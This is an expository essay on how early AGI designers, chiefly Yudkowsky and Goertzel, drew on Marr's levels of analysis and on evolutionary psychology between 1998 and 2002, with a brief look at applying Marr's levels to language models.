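# What the designers of general AI took from cognitive science, 1998 to 2002

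## Who drew up plans for general AI between 1998 and 2002

General AI, or AGI, is an artificial system that can learn and solve problems across domains, unlike a program for a single task such as chess. Between 1998 and 2002, a few people outside mainstream AI research published plans for such a system, describing the parts of a whole artificial mind and how they would work together. Most of these plans came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, and Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had left university teaching to run a software company.

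Yudkowsky and Goertzel both drew on cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. Many cognitive scientists treat thinking as information processing, in which the mind holds representations of things and carries out procedures on them. A psychologist who takes this view can write a theory of analogy-making, for example, as a computer program, run it, and compare its answers with people's. An engineer can also read such a theory as a rough design for a machine, as Yudkowsky and Goertzel did.

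### AI research in the late 1990s

The founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines. One early attempt, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller goals until simple rules of thumb could deal with them. It solved puzzles but did not learn. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field by the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007), mainstream researchers turned from general-purpose systems to particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard.

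Expert systems were the commercial form of that turn. An engineer interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A separate program then chained the rules together to reach a diagnosis. Businesses did use expert systems, but promoters had sold them as substitutes for human experts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called that substitution "the great failed venture-capitalist-attracting promise" of AI. His phrase is partisan, since he was proposing a rival programme, but the disappointment was common knowledge by then.

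Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s, tried to combine the pieces into one intelligent system and also fell short. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a printed collection with the same title as Wang's page, blame its failure on the lack of any underlying theory of mind. They think other researchers then drew the wrong lesson and gave up on integration altogether. They call what was left "narrow AI", meaning programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving or algebra, and they grant that some of these have been extremely successful. They open their book with a complaint made in 2000 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

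Some projects inside the universities did address the whole mind. Allen Newell's Soar and ACT-R both aimed to model human cognition in one framework, and Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s, aimed to write all of common sense down in formal logic. Goertzel and Pennachin knew these projects and thought them inadequate, Soar because Newell had not designed it for autonomy or self-understanding, and ACT-R because it seemed to lack the machinery for creative thought on a large scale. The outsiders also wanted a theory of the whole mind, but they wanted to build such a mind soon and were willing to invent the theory themselves where psychologists had not supplied one.

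One reason to turn to psychology was that AI in 1998 offered many separate tools to anyone building a complete mind, but very little guidance on how to combine them. Yudkowsky (2002) makes this point in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* about the field's standard methods. A programmer can get a search tree, neural network, genetic algorithm or semantic network running with nothing else in place. A semantic network, for example, stores knowledge as named tokens that get their meaning only from labelled links to other tokens, such as an "is a" link from "dog" to "mammal". Yudkowsky remarks that one can write such a network out on paper. It was easy to reuse because it needs no memory system or senses around it, but he thought researchers could learn almost nothing from it about how a mind fits together.

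He attributed the habit to "physics envy", the hope that intelligence would turn out to rest on one simple principle, as planetary motion does. He thought intelligence was more like a body, a system of parts, many of which have functions purely internal to the mind. The heart, for example, supplies oxygen to the organs an animal uses to catch prey, as it does to the rest of the body, and the body stops working without it. Such parts are modules, meaning that each specializes in one function and can be described separately from the rest. Psychologists and neuroscientists had been proposing modules for decades, so their work was the natural place to look for a list of parts.

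### Yudkowsky's documents

Yudkowsky never attended college, as Scientific American later noted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He published on his own website and argued about his work on mailing lists. His first plan, "Coding a Transhuman AI", began as a reply to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that an AI of human ability would necessarily lead to one that surpassed humans. Yudkowsky (1998) announced it on 7 September 1998, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, as a temporary version, 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. It covered "domdules" (domain modules, each for one kind of subject matter), a world-model, symbols, memory, self-awareness and goals.

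That question explains the kind of AI he wanted. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post from November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) says that he invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would start below human intelligence, redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and go on until it ran out of hardware or could make better hardware itself. A blueprint for a seed AI therefore had to describe a working mind that could understand how it worked.

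*The Plan to Singularity*, from the same period, deals more with strategy than with technical design. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that somebody would otherwise develop nanotechnology first and fight a war with it. The plan called for open-source development, an AI industry to fund it and a nonprofit institute to lead it. Only the institute came about in that form. It started in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky then marked much of the plan as obsolete because he had come to think that a small private team might be able to build the AI.

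He had reached that view while rewriting the blueprint. On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", with 180 kilobytes published and more to follow. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" replaced that text in 2001. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June of that year, covers how to design an AI's goals and make them benevolent. In February 2002 Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that the work of building a seed AI would be 80 per cent general intelligence, 10 per cent self-improvement and 10 per cent friendliness.

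*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* is the last and most careful of the plans. Yudkowsky released a draft in April 2002, but it wasn't published until 2007, as a chapter of more than a hundred pages in Goertzel and Pennachin's collection. Of the plans, it looks the most like an academic paper and cites psychologists and biologists throughout, so it is the best evidence for what Yudkowsky took from whom. The editors placed it among the approaches that begin from "a maverick cognitive science theory".

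None of this was a running program. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, August 2001) listed the steps towards building that year's design ("GISAI" stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI"). The first was to get the parts working in isolation. The next was to have them produce a single thought together, after the programmers had worked out every move in advance.

### Goertzel, Webmind and two colleagues

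Goertzel came to the subject from academia. His résumé records a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1989, then posts in mathematics, computer science and psychology departments in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. During those years he published four research books: *The Structure of Intelligence* and *The Evolving Mind* (both 1993), *Chaotic Logic* (1994) and *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997). In them he developed his psynet model, a theory of mind as a self-organizing network of agents that recognize patterns in one another and create new agents. He had hoped to turn it into a rigorous mathematical theory. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) admits that he failed and says that either he or modern mathematics was not up to the task.

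In 1997 Goertzel founded a company, Intelligenesis, later Webmind Inc., to build and sell a thinking machine along these lines. In the meantime, the company planned to support itself with a program for predicting financial markets from the news. At the height of the internet boom, Goertzel helped raise roughly 21 million dollars from private investors. At its largest, the company had more than eighty people reporting to him. Goertzel recalls that one backer used to recommend the company to others as a good story for cocktail parties, whether or not it turned out to be a swindle. The money ran out in March 2001, and Webmind closed on 2 April.

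Unlike Yudkowsky, Goertzel had code and a staff to write it, and he found out early which questions the books had not answered. His earlier prototypes had been simple, and he writes that the software engineering alone took far longer than he had projected. The company treated most of his work from 1998 to 2001 as proprietary, so the public record for those years consists largely of informal writing. *Wild Computing* (Goertzel 1999), a short book he put on the web, collects pieces from March 1997 to March 1999 on the internet as a setting for AI, with a chapter each on the psynet model and the Webmind architecture. An academic publisher released *Creating Internet Intelligence* in 2002. By then Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, his co-editor, had started on a successor system, Novamente.

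Pei Wang worked at Webmind, and Goertzel called him the company's "true AI guru". He was building NARS, a reasoning system with its own logic for drawing conclusions with too little knowledge and time. Peter Voss was designing a2i2, a system in which several kinds of neural-network learning would work together. Both men contributed chapters to the collection that Goertzel and Pennachin began assembling in 2001 under the working title *Real AI*. The editors changed the title to *Artificial General Intelligence*, and Wang dates the start of AGI as a research field to that book.

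### The list of 10 September 1998

Three days after he announced his first blueprint, Yudkowsky was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI advances through a few large insights or a great many small ones. To show that large insights exist and can be stated briefly, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, gave one-sentence summaries of five pieces of earlier work that he had borrowed from.

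Hearsay II was a program for understanding speech, developed over five years with American military funding. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present it both as a solution to that problem and as a general way of getting independent processes to cooperate. Speech is ambiguous at every stage, because a stretch of sound fits several syllables and a run of syllables fits several words. The program's predecessor, Hearsay I, followed one interpretation until it failed, then backed up to try another.

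Hearsay II stores competing guesses in one shared data structure, the "blackboard", arranged by level from bits of sound up to whole phrases. A set of specialist procedures works on the blackboard. Each has a trigger, which is a pattern on the blackboard, and an action, which adds or revises a guess. A procedure for words might fire when likely syllables appear and post the words they could make up. A procedure for grammar can then fire on two neighbouring words and post a prediction about the next one, which the word procedure can check against the sound. Evidence thus moves both up and down the levels. The procedures never call each other and interact only through the blackboard, so a programmer can add or remove one without rewriting the rest.

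Yudkowsky told programmers to use "lots of little procedures, invoked by global data and modifying global data" instead of a hierarchy of procedures with private data. This approach would have appealed to someone who wanted a mind made of modules and needed a way to connect them. The blueprint he had just announced is similar, with domain modules and a world-model to integrate them, but the similarity doesn't prove that one came from the other.

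The next entry is the work of David Marr, a British scientist who studied vision. In Yudkowsky's summary, vision extracts simple features from pixels and then more complex features from the simple ones. The third entry is neural networks, in which many small, trainable elements capture a pattern that no one has programmed explicitly. The fourth is Copycat, a program from Douglas Hofstadter's research group that solves analogies between strings of letters. Yudkowsky concludes from Copycat that an analogy consists of many smaller bonds and groupings, and that bonds between the high-level features make the whole coherent. Goertzel had reviewed Hofstadter's book on this work, *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, in 1995.

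Lenat's Eurisko was a program that used heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next without guaranteeing success. Yudkowsky wrote that heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics themselves, and so improve themselves. This is a simple form of the idea behind seed AI, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI.

In 1998 Yudkowsky encountered cognitive science mostly through software. Four of the five entries in the list are computer programs or programming techniques, and Marr's theory appealed to him partly because it had produced working computer models. The list includes no experiments on human subjects and no evolutionary psychology, which he put at the front of the 2002 paper.

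He also told Hanson that his "major design gap" was symbol formation, or how a system might arrive at a concept by itself instead of getting it from a programmer. It was still on his to-do list in August 2001. The programmers would first write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand and get it to work. Then they would delete it, put the AI in a simple model world where the concept was obvious and useful, and see whether the AI formed the symbol again.

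## Marr's levels of analysis and the five layers of a designed mind

David Marr, the vision scientist on Yudkowsky's 1998 list, held that fully understanding a system that processes information, whether a brain or a machine, requires being able to describe it in three ways. He explains them using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (Marr, 1982).

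An analysis at the computational level explains what a machine computes and why. Marr's example is a cash register, which adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent nothing. These are the mathematical rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr says that together they define addition.

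The algorithmic level describes how the computation is done. The designer of the register has to choose a way of writing numbers, and then a procedure that works on numbers in that form, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The choice of notation affects the choice of procedure. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in the other two.

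The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions a computer that plays perfect tic-tac-toe and is made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". He thought the computational level mattered most, and that neuroscientists and AI researchers had both neglected it. He compared studying only neurons to understand perception with studying only feathers to understand how birds fly, which first requires aerodynamics. AI researchers had too often mistaken a working program for a theory of the task, so they could find out whether the program handled a new case only by running it.

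Marr's work on stereo vision, the judging of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images, shows why he separated the levels of analysis. He and Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm for it in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first and suggested that it uses something like the second. The theory of what the brain has to compute stayed the same. At the end of *Vision* (1982), Marr says that understanding stereo vision requires understanding uniqueness, meaning that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and continuity, meaning that depth mostly changes smoothly. Nobody would find these facts about the world by looking at neurons.

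### From image to shape

The retina supplies an array of light intensities, and a person works out the shape of a cat from them. Marr thought that no system could do this in one step, so he proposed a series of representations, each making the next easier to compute.

The primal sketch records intensity changes in the image and their arrangement, as edges, blobs, line endings and groups of these. The 2½-D sketch gives the orientation and rough distance of each visible patch of surface from the viewer's position. The 3-D model describes the object's shape as volumes attached to a hierarchy of axes. This description stays the same when the viewer moves, so it can be used to recognise the object from a new angle.

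A lecture that Elizabeth Warrington gave at MIT in 1973 persuaded Marr that vision alone could work out an object's shape, without knowledge of the object's use. Warrington had studied patients with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. Those with damage on the right recognised a water pail from the side but denied that it could be a pail when they saw it from above. Patients with damage on the left had often lost their language and could not say what the pail was for, but they could convey that they understood its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use. Computer vision researchers then assumed the opposite. One program identified a dark blob as a telephone by relying on the knowledge that desks have telephones on them and that telephones are black.

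### What Yudkowsky took from Marr

Yudkowsky borrowed Marr's stages of vision but wanted to apply them to computer code. In a mailing-list post of June 1999, he credits Marr with having invented domdules in advance, then adds that an AI needs "2.5D code" rather than 2.5D vision. He reasoned that an AI is already surrounded by programs, so it should learn to perceive code. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he calls the part that would do this the "codic cortex" and says he means the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The codic cortex would notice a program's low-level features, then its mid-level and high-level ones, but it would not turn goals into designs.

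*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* also cites Marr on how vision extracts features in layers. Yudkowsky writes that the human visual cortex deals with edges, shading and the textures of curved surfaces but "does not know about butterflies", which people learn about by seeing some. This fits what Marr learned from Warrington's patients, who could see an object's shape without knowing what the object was.

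Marr and Yudkowsky disagree about the word "symbol". Yudkowsky avoided it because AI researchers used it for a bare token in a program. Marr similarly complained that some colleagues mistook lists of attributes in LISP, AI's favourite programming language, for a theory of knowledge. But he called his own approach symbolic in *Early Processing of Visual Information*, and *On the Purpose of Low-level Vision* argues that early vision should encode everything useful in the image in "a vocabulary of very low-level symbols". The disagreement is mostly verbal, because Marr's symbols stand for edges and blobs that the system has computed from the light, so they do not get their meaning from links to other tokens. One real difference is that Yudkowsky also needed his stages to run in reverse to produce mental images.

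None of these passages names the computational, algorithmic or implementation level. Cognitive scientists now know Marr best for these three levels, but Yudkowsky credits him with an account of what lies between pixels and objects.

### The case for building a mind without copying the brain

The designers held a view that Marr's levels support, which philosophers call functionalism. It holds that what makes something a memory or a belief is the job it does, whatever it is made of. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) states that mind is "not tied to any particular set of physical processes or structures". He uses "mind" to mean a pattern of organization that can arise in a brain or a computer, and he makes the point without citing Marr. Yudkowsky judged a design by the intelligence it produced, not by its likeness to a brain. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous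 template", though he warned that engineers who tidied up the human design might leave out something important.

One can set out the reasoning as an argument with two premises:

1. Engineers can specify what a mind does without specifying its hardware.
2. Cognitive scientists can find that specification.
3. Therefore, engineers can build a general intelligence without copying the brain.

Goertzel called it a serious objection that nobody may be able to work out a design except by copying the brain closely or running something like evolution again. He answered that he and his colleagues had pieced together a workable design from psychology, neurophysiology, mathematics and philosophy. Webmind closed before finishing the system, so he had no working mind to support this claim.

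The first premise is clearly true of addition and tic-tac-toe, but it is harder to apply to a whole mind, because the hardware limits which procedures are practical. Marr points out that connections are easy to make in the brain, where they grow in three dimensions and outnumber the nerve cells by about ten thousand to one. In a conventional computer, connections are only about as numerous as the gates, the basic switching elements, and it is often better to run steps one after another. He also says that a programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one. This answers the objection that a computer could never do what a brain does, but the serial version might take far too long.

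Yudkowsky notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in less than a second must take fewer than 200 steps in sequence. The brain manages this because it has a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, working at once. A PC in 2002 ran at about two billion cycles a second but did very few things at a time. If it had run at 200 cycles a second, he says, it would have needed a hundred trillion processors to do anything interesting in real time.

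Yudkowsky takes memory as an example and supposes that when something reminds a person of an earlier event, the brain has compared the present scene with every stored memory at once. He had no particular evidence that it works this way, but it could. A programmer might then try to reproduce this comparison as efficiently as possible on ordinary machines. The alternative is to ask what the process would look like if it had evolved on a computer. He suggests "fuzzy hashing", a long serial calculation that gives similar memories the same code, so that the machine has to search only a small group. Such a system might miss associations that are obvious to a person and have to make up for it with longer chains of reasoning.

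Engineers have since done well with the first approach. The attention mechanism in a language model compares the current word with all the earlier words in its context, on chips designed for parallel arithmetic. It searches a text rather than a lifetime of memories, but it is much closer to the huge comparison than to fuzzy hashing.

Neurons also tolerate errors. A small random change to a neural network usually makes its output only slightly worse, whereas one wrong bit can crash an ordinary program. Yudkowsky expected that programmers would have to design this tolerance into an AI because the hardware would not provide it. Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, went further in a position paper for a 2008 conference on general AI. He suggested that even single-celled animals cope with a changing environment because of randomness at the lowest levels of their operation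 and the way the levels interact. If he is right, an engineer who specified only the top level might leave out what produces this ability.

The first premise therefore holds as a claim about what is possible, but it is a poor guide to dividing up the work. In Yudkowsky's example, changing the hardware changes which memories come to mind, and recalling memories is part of what a mind does.

The second premise is weaker. Shoppers' expectations nearly determine what a cash register should compute, though even here Marr overlooked a gap. A register that cubed two prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four of his rules, yet it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Ruling this out requires a further expectation, that two such items cost two dollars. Nobody had a comparable list of expectations for intelligence. Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability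 to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", which he called a purely behavioural definition, and many different designs might satisfy it. He guessed that by 2050 scientists would have laws listing the structures and processes that any sufficiently intelligent system must have, but in 2001 he had to choose them himself.

Behaviour does not determine which algorithm a system uses either. Marr's two procedures for stereo vision computed the same thing, so he needed evidence about how human vision behaves at its limits, where different procedures fail in different ways, to choose between them. Psychologists could run such tests on one part of vision, but they had no comparable tests for a whole mind.

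Marr thought that some problems had no neat specification. *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems* discusses his essay "Artificial Intelligence—a personal view", in which he distinguishes two types of problem. In the convenient type, one can say what a system computes and why before asking how. In the other, many processes act at the same time, and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. His example was protein folding. If much of human thinking is like that, psychologists have no short specification to give engineers. Thirty years after Marr's book, Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, still described the study of what the brain computes, and why, as ongoing.

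### Yudkowsky's five layers

Yudkowsky responded to the missing specification with his own theory, "deliberative general intelligence". It describes a mind in five layers, each of which uses the one beneath it.

| Layer | What it does | Where its contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Runs the programs and stores the data, as neurons do in people | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Extract features from input, from simple to complex | Programmers design them; in people, mostly genes |
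| Concepts | Sort experience into reusable categories, such as "red" | The system learns them |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts into a single structure, such as a sentence | The system makes them on the spot |
| Deliberation | Explains, predicts, plans and designs | Sequences of thoughts |

The word "levels" in Yudkowsky's title has a different meaning from Marr's. Marr's levels are three ways of describing one system. A cash register, for example, can be described by the addition it performs, its procedure for carrying digits, or its transistors. Yudkowsky's levels are layers of parts, each built from the one below, as organs are made of tissues and tissues of cells. A concept uses the features of a modality but is a separate thing from it. One can ask all three of Marr's questions about any single layer, such as the sensory modalities. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between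 Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, treats levels of organization and levels of explanation as two separate dimensions. The code layer is the easiest to misread because it resembles Marr's implementation level, but in Yudkowsky's scheme code is the material from which programmers make the modalities.

He did not expect the upper layers to appear by themselves once the lower ones were running. Evolution has shaped the body's organs as well as its cells, and he thought each layer of a mind would likewise have its own complexity. He also thought a mind needed the right five layers, with suitable senses and concepts, rather than just any five.

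Goertzel tested the scheme in April 2002 with an example from mathematics. He made up a concept, a class of functions whose third derivative stays within certain limits, and asked how anyone could say he had learned it when he had simply invented it. Yudkowsky named it the "dodomorphic fizzbin" and replied that Goertzel had both invented and learned it, in different layers. Goertzel invented it by deliberating, and his mind then formed a concept from the result. Yudkowsky separated thoughts from deliberation in much the same way. A person who is writing a paper and wants ice cream has one thought at a time, but the thoughts can alternate between two lines of deliberation.

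Goertzel's stronger objection was that a new mathematical idea may come from combining old ideas directly, without perception. Yudkowsky answered that perception includes more than the senses, and that a mathematician perceives abstract objects in the imagination. Goertzel then wondered how to tell perception from cognition. This is a fair criticism. Yudkowsky claimed that concepts rest on perception, and the more kinds of imagining he counts as perception, the less that claim rules out. The two still disagreed about design. Goertzel wanted a system that could build new concepts out of the internal parts of old ones, but Yudkowsky thought that people do not work this way and that a young AI should not start by doing so.

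### The mistake of leaving out layers

Yudkowsky used the layers to explain what had gone wrong in AI. He thought the most damaging single mistake was to build a high-level process without the layers beneath it. For example, a programmer who wants a machine to reason about butterflies creates a token called "butterfly" and writes rules for it. The machine cannot use this token to recognise a butterfly or help it picture a blue one, as a person can with a concept formed from many sightings.

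A system that works only with tokens needs a rule for each fact about journeys, and there is no end to such facts. One is that anyone who travels from A to B and from B to C has travelled from A to C. Another is that if two people are on the same direct road to B and one overtakes the other, the one in front is now closer to B. A system that can picture the road can read these facts off the picture. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a machine that stores the answer to every possible sum because its makers do not know how to add.

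He thought that programmers were especially likely to make this mistake. A programmer solves a problem in thought and then translates the solution into code, leaving out the processes that made the thinking possible. This works for payroll software, where the problem is known in advance, but a general AI has to find solutions itself.

The second mistake, which he ranked just below the first, was to write in by hand what a system should learn. The two mistakes usually occurred together, and he admitted that it was hard to tell which had caused a given failure. He also conceded that his comparison with addition did not prove that missing layers caused AI's troubles. His diagnosis explains why hand-written rules multiplied, but slow computers and a shortage of data also fit the same history. He had no working system with all five layers to compare with the failures.

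### Marr's levels and language models

Cognitive scientists now apply Marr's levels to AI systems that engineers have already built. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a large neural network trained on text learns procedures that nobody wrote and that are hard to read.

The engineers know the training task, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used this as a computational-level description. They reasoned that a system trained this way should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that ought to make no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. People probably write 30 more often. GPT-4 also decoded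 a simple cipher correctly for 51 per cent of likely sentences and 13 per cent of unlikely strings of words.

At the algorithmic level, researchers borrow methods from psychology. They ask a model how similar pairs of colours or musical notes are, then map them so that similar ones are close together. For models trained largely on text, the maps were much like those made from people's answers, with colours in a wheel and notes in a spiral where notes an octave apart are close together.

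These results count against part of Yudkowsky's scheme. He told Goertzel in 2002 that the web was unsuitable for teaching a young AI, because the part it could understand was too simple to be useful and the useful part was too complex. Language models have since learned a great deal from the web, including facts about colour, without a programmer-designed sense of sight. The broader idea of layers holds up better, because a language model has many layers of learned features between its input and output words and so is not the bare token system he was attacking.

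At the implementation level, researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. They have used this method to find components that help a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. But Ku and colleagues warn that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since the learned connections are both the procedure and the mechanism that carries it out. They also mention an older argument, from researchers who model human thought with neural networks, that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation.

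Yudkowsky and Goertzel planned to write a specification and then build the machine. Engineers built language models first, and scientists are now looking for the specification. The conclusion of the functionalist argument has therefore held up better than its second premise, since engineers have built systems with broad abilities without copying the brain or waiting for psychologists to tell them what a mind computes.

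Goertzel's argument that intelligence does not depend on its medium may not carry over to consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess whether an AI is conscious, has counterparts to Marr's first two levels but splits implementation into three: the physical system's own causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's connection with its environment. Someone could accept Goertzel's argument and still think that consciousness depends on one of these three.

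## The complex-adaptation argument from evolutionary psychology

Marr had a theory of one part of the mind. Yudkowsky turned to evolutionary psychology for a view of how many parts a mind has and where they come from. Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Introduction*, define evolutionary psychology as psychology that makes use of evolutionary biology. Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, had been developing the approach since the late 1980s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* dates the approach's wide public notice to *The Adapted Mind*, the 1992 book they edited with Jerome Barkow. By 2002 Yudkowsky was presenting his whole theory of intelligence within Tooby and Cosmides's framework.

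He drew two conclusions from this argument about how evolution makes complicated things. The first is that intelligence is a system of many interdependent parts, with no single essence. The second is that an AI will not be selfish, resentful or fond of power unless someone builds it that way.

### The blank slate and the specialized mind

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, attack a set of assumptions they call the Standard Social Science Model. As they reconstruct it, the reasoning starts from the facts that babies are much the same everywhere and that adults differ greatly from one society to another. Something constant cannot explain something that varies, so human nature cannot explain how adults think. Babies also lack nearly every adult skill, so the skills must come from outside, from culture. On this view, the mind contributes only a general ability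 to learn. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, one of their main targets, compared the mind to a computer that gets its programs from the surrounding culture.

Tooby and Cosmides admit that such a short sketch distorts the views of many individual scholars. They accept the first fact but reject most of what follows. Babies also lack teeth, they point out, and nobody concludes that children acquire teeth from their culture. They also deny that inborn structure makes people rigid. A computer with no programs does nothing, and adding programs lets it respond to its surroundings in more ways. They write, "Evolved structure does not constrain; it creates or enables." Finally, they argue that a mind with only general-purpose learning could not do what people do, such as see, learn a language, read an expression or choose a mate.

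Tooby and Cosmides propose the Integrated Causal Model as an alternative to the Standard Social Science Model. It treats the mind as a collection of information-processing mechanisms, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which natural selection built to solve the recurring problems of hunter-gatherer life. Many of these mechanisms deal with one kind of problem and have built-in assumptions suited to it. They also produce part of the content of culture, which other people then adopt or change. The model is "integrated" because it connects the social sciences to biology.

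Tooby and Cosmides's best example is vision, for which they cite Marr. The biologist Richard Lewontin had suggested that human thinking might be a side effect of a larger brain, which evolved for other reasons. They reply that even the fiercest critics accept that one psychological mechanism, the eye, is a well-engineered adaptation. The eye and the brain areas behind it use light to determine what is in front of the animal, and the eye does no mechanical or chemical work for the body. Even seeing an object as the same colour from morning to evening takes special machinery, because the light falling on it changes so much.

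Vision is good evidence against the view that selection shapes bodies but not minds. It is a weaker guide to the rest of the mind, because it is ancient, other animals have it, and its task hardly changes from one generation to the next. Some other mental abilities, such as algebra, played no part in our ancestors' survival.

### Why everyone has the same complex parts

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that although people differ genetically, sexual reproduction prevents their minds from differing in any complicated part of their design. An organ such as the uterus needs hundreds or thousands of genes, and its parts are of little use without one another. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If the genes for the organ varied from person to person, this shuffling would break up the set in every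 generation, and hardly anyone would inherit all of it. A complex adaptation can therefore last only if nearly everyone carries every gene it needs.

Yudkowsky puts numbers on this. Suppose that an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. A fifth of the population has each gene, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another. The chance of having all five is

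0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or 1 in 3,125. Most people would carry a gene or two for an eye, and nearly everyone would be blind.

The example is deliberately crude. People have two copies of most genes, and if one good copy were enough, a gene with a frequency of 20 per cent would be present in 36 per cent of people. About 1 person in 165 would have a complete eye, so almost the whole species would still be blind. When more genes are needed, each must be much more common for many people to have the full set. With 100 genes, each present in 95 per cent of people, only about 1 person in 170 has them all. With 1,000 genes, each must be present in about 99.99 per cent of people before nine people in ten have them all.

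The same arithmetic explains how genes become that common. While the other four genes are each at 20 per cent, a new gene for a lens helps only 1 in 625 (0.2⁴) of the people who carry it, so selection barely favours it. But once nearly everyone has a light-sensitive patch with a nerve behind it, even a poor lens helps nearly everyone who inherits one, and the gene spreads. Selection cannot favour a part for its future usefulness, so evolution builds complex organs by adding one immediately useful part at a time to parts that are already widespread.

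Tooby and Cosmides allow several exceptions. A single gene can determine which of two designs develops when everyone carries the other genes for both, as a gene on the Y chromosome does for sex. In alligators, the temperature of the egg determines sex instead. A trait that depends on one gene, such as the ability to digest milk, can be common in one population and rare in another. Selection can maintain two variants if each does better when rare. People can also differ in degree. Stomachs vary in size and acidity without being different organs, and Tooby and Cosmides suppose that some people have a "shorter fuse" than others though everyone has the same mechanism for aggression.

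Studies of heritability can mislead an engineer because heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people. The heritability of having two legs is about zero, because almost everyone is born with two, yet legs certainly depend on genes. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should pay little attention to what makes one person slightly cleverer than another, and that they needed to understand the huge amount of machinery that separates any person from an amoeba.

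The universality argument is sound within these limits, but it does not show how many mechanisms a mind contains. A single powerful, general learning mechanism would also need many genes working together, so by the same reasoning everyone would have it. Tooby and Cosmides needed other arguments to show that the mind contains many mechanisms.

### Physics envy

In one of those arguments, Tooby and Cosmides say that psychologists preferred a few general mechanisms because they followed the example of physicists, who explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible. They think this is the wrong model because studying organisms is more like taking apart a machine that someone else designed. The machine may contain many different components that make sense only together, and evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build on simple, general principles.

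Yudkowsky quotes this passage to support his complaint about physics envy, the search for a single principle of intelligence, which he blamed for much of AI's history of failed promises. Researchers would pick one feature of the mind, such as logic, parallel processing or fuzziness, treat it as the key, and leave out everything else. When the result was not intelligent, they discarded the idea and tried another, as physicists discard a refuted theory, although the old idea might have made a useful component.

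He also thought that AI researchers were searching for a fundamental layer they already knew. A physicist can win a Nobel Prize for finding a deeper layer beneath known phenomena, but everyone in AI knows that the deepest layer is ones and zeros, and the difficulty is in arranging them. Knowing that bicycles consist of atoms does not help anyone build a bicycle. Early neural network enthusiasts had boasted that they were using the brain's parallel architecture. He replied that they should at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong.

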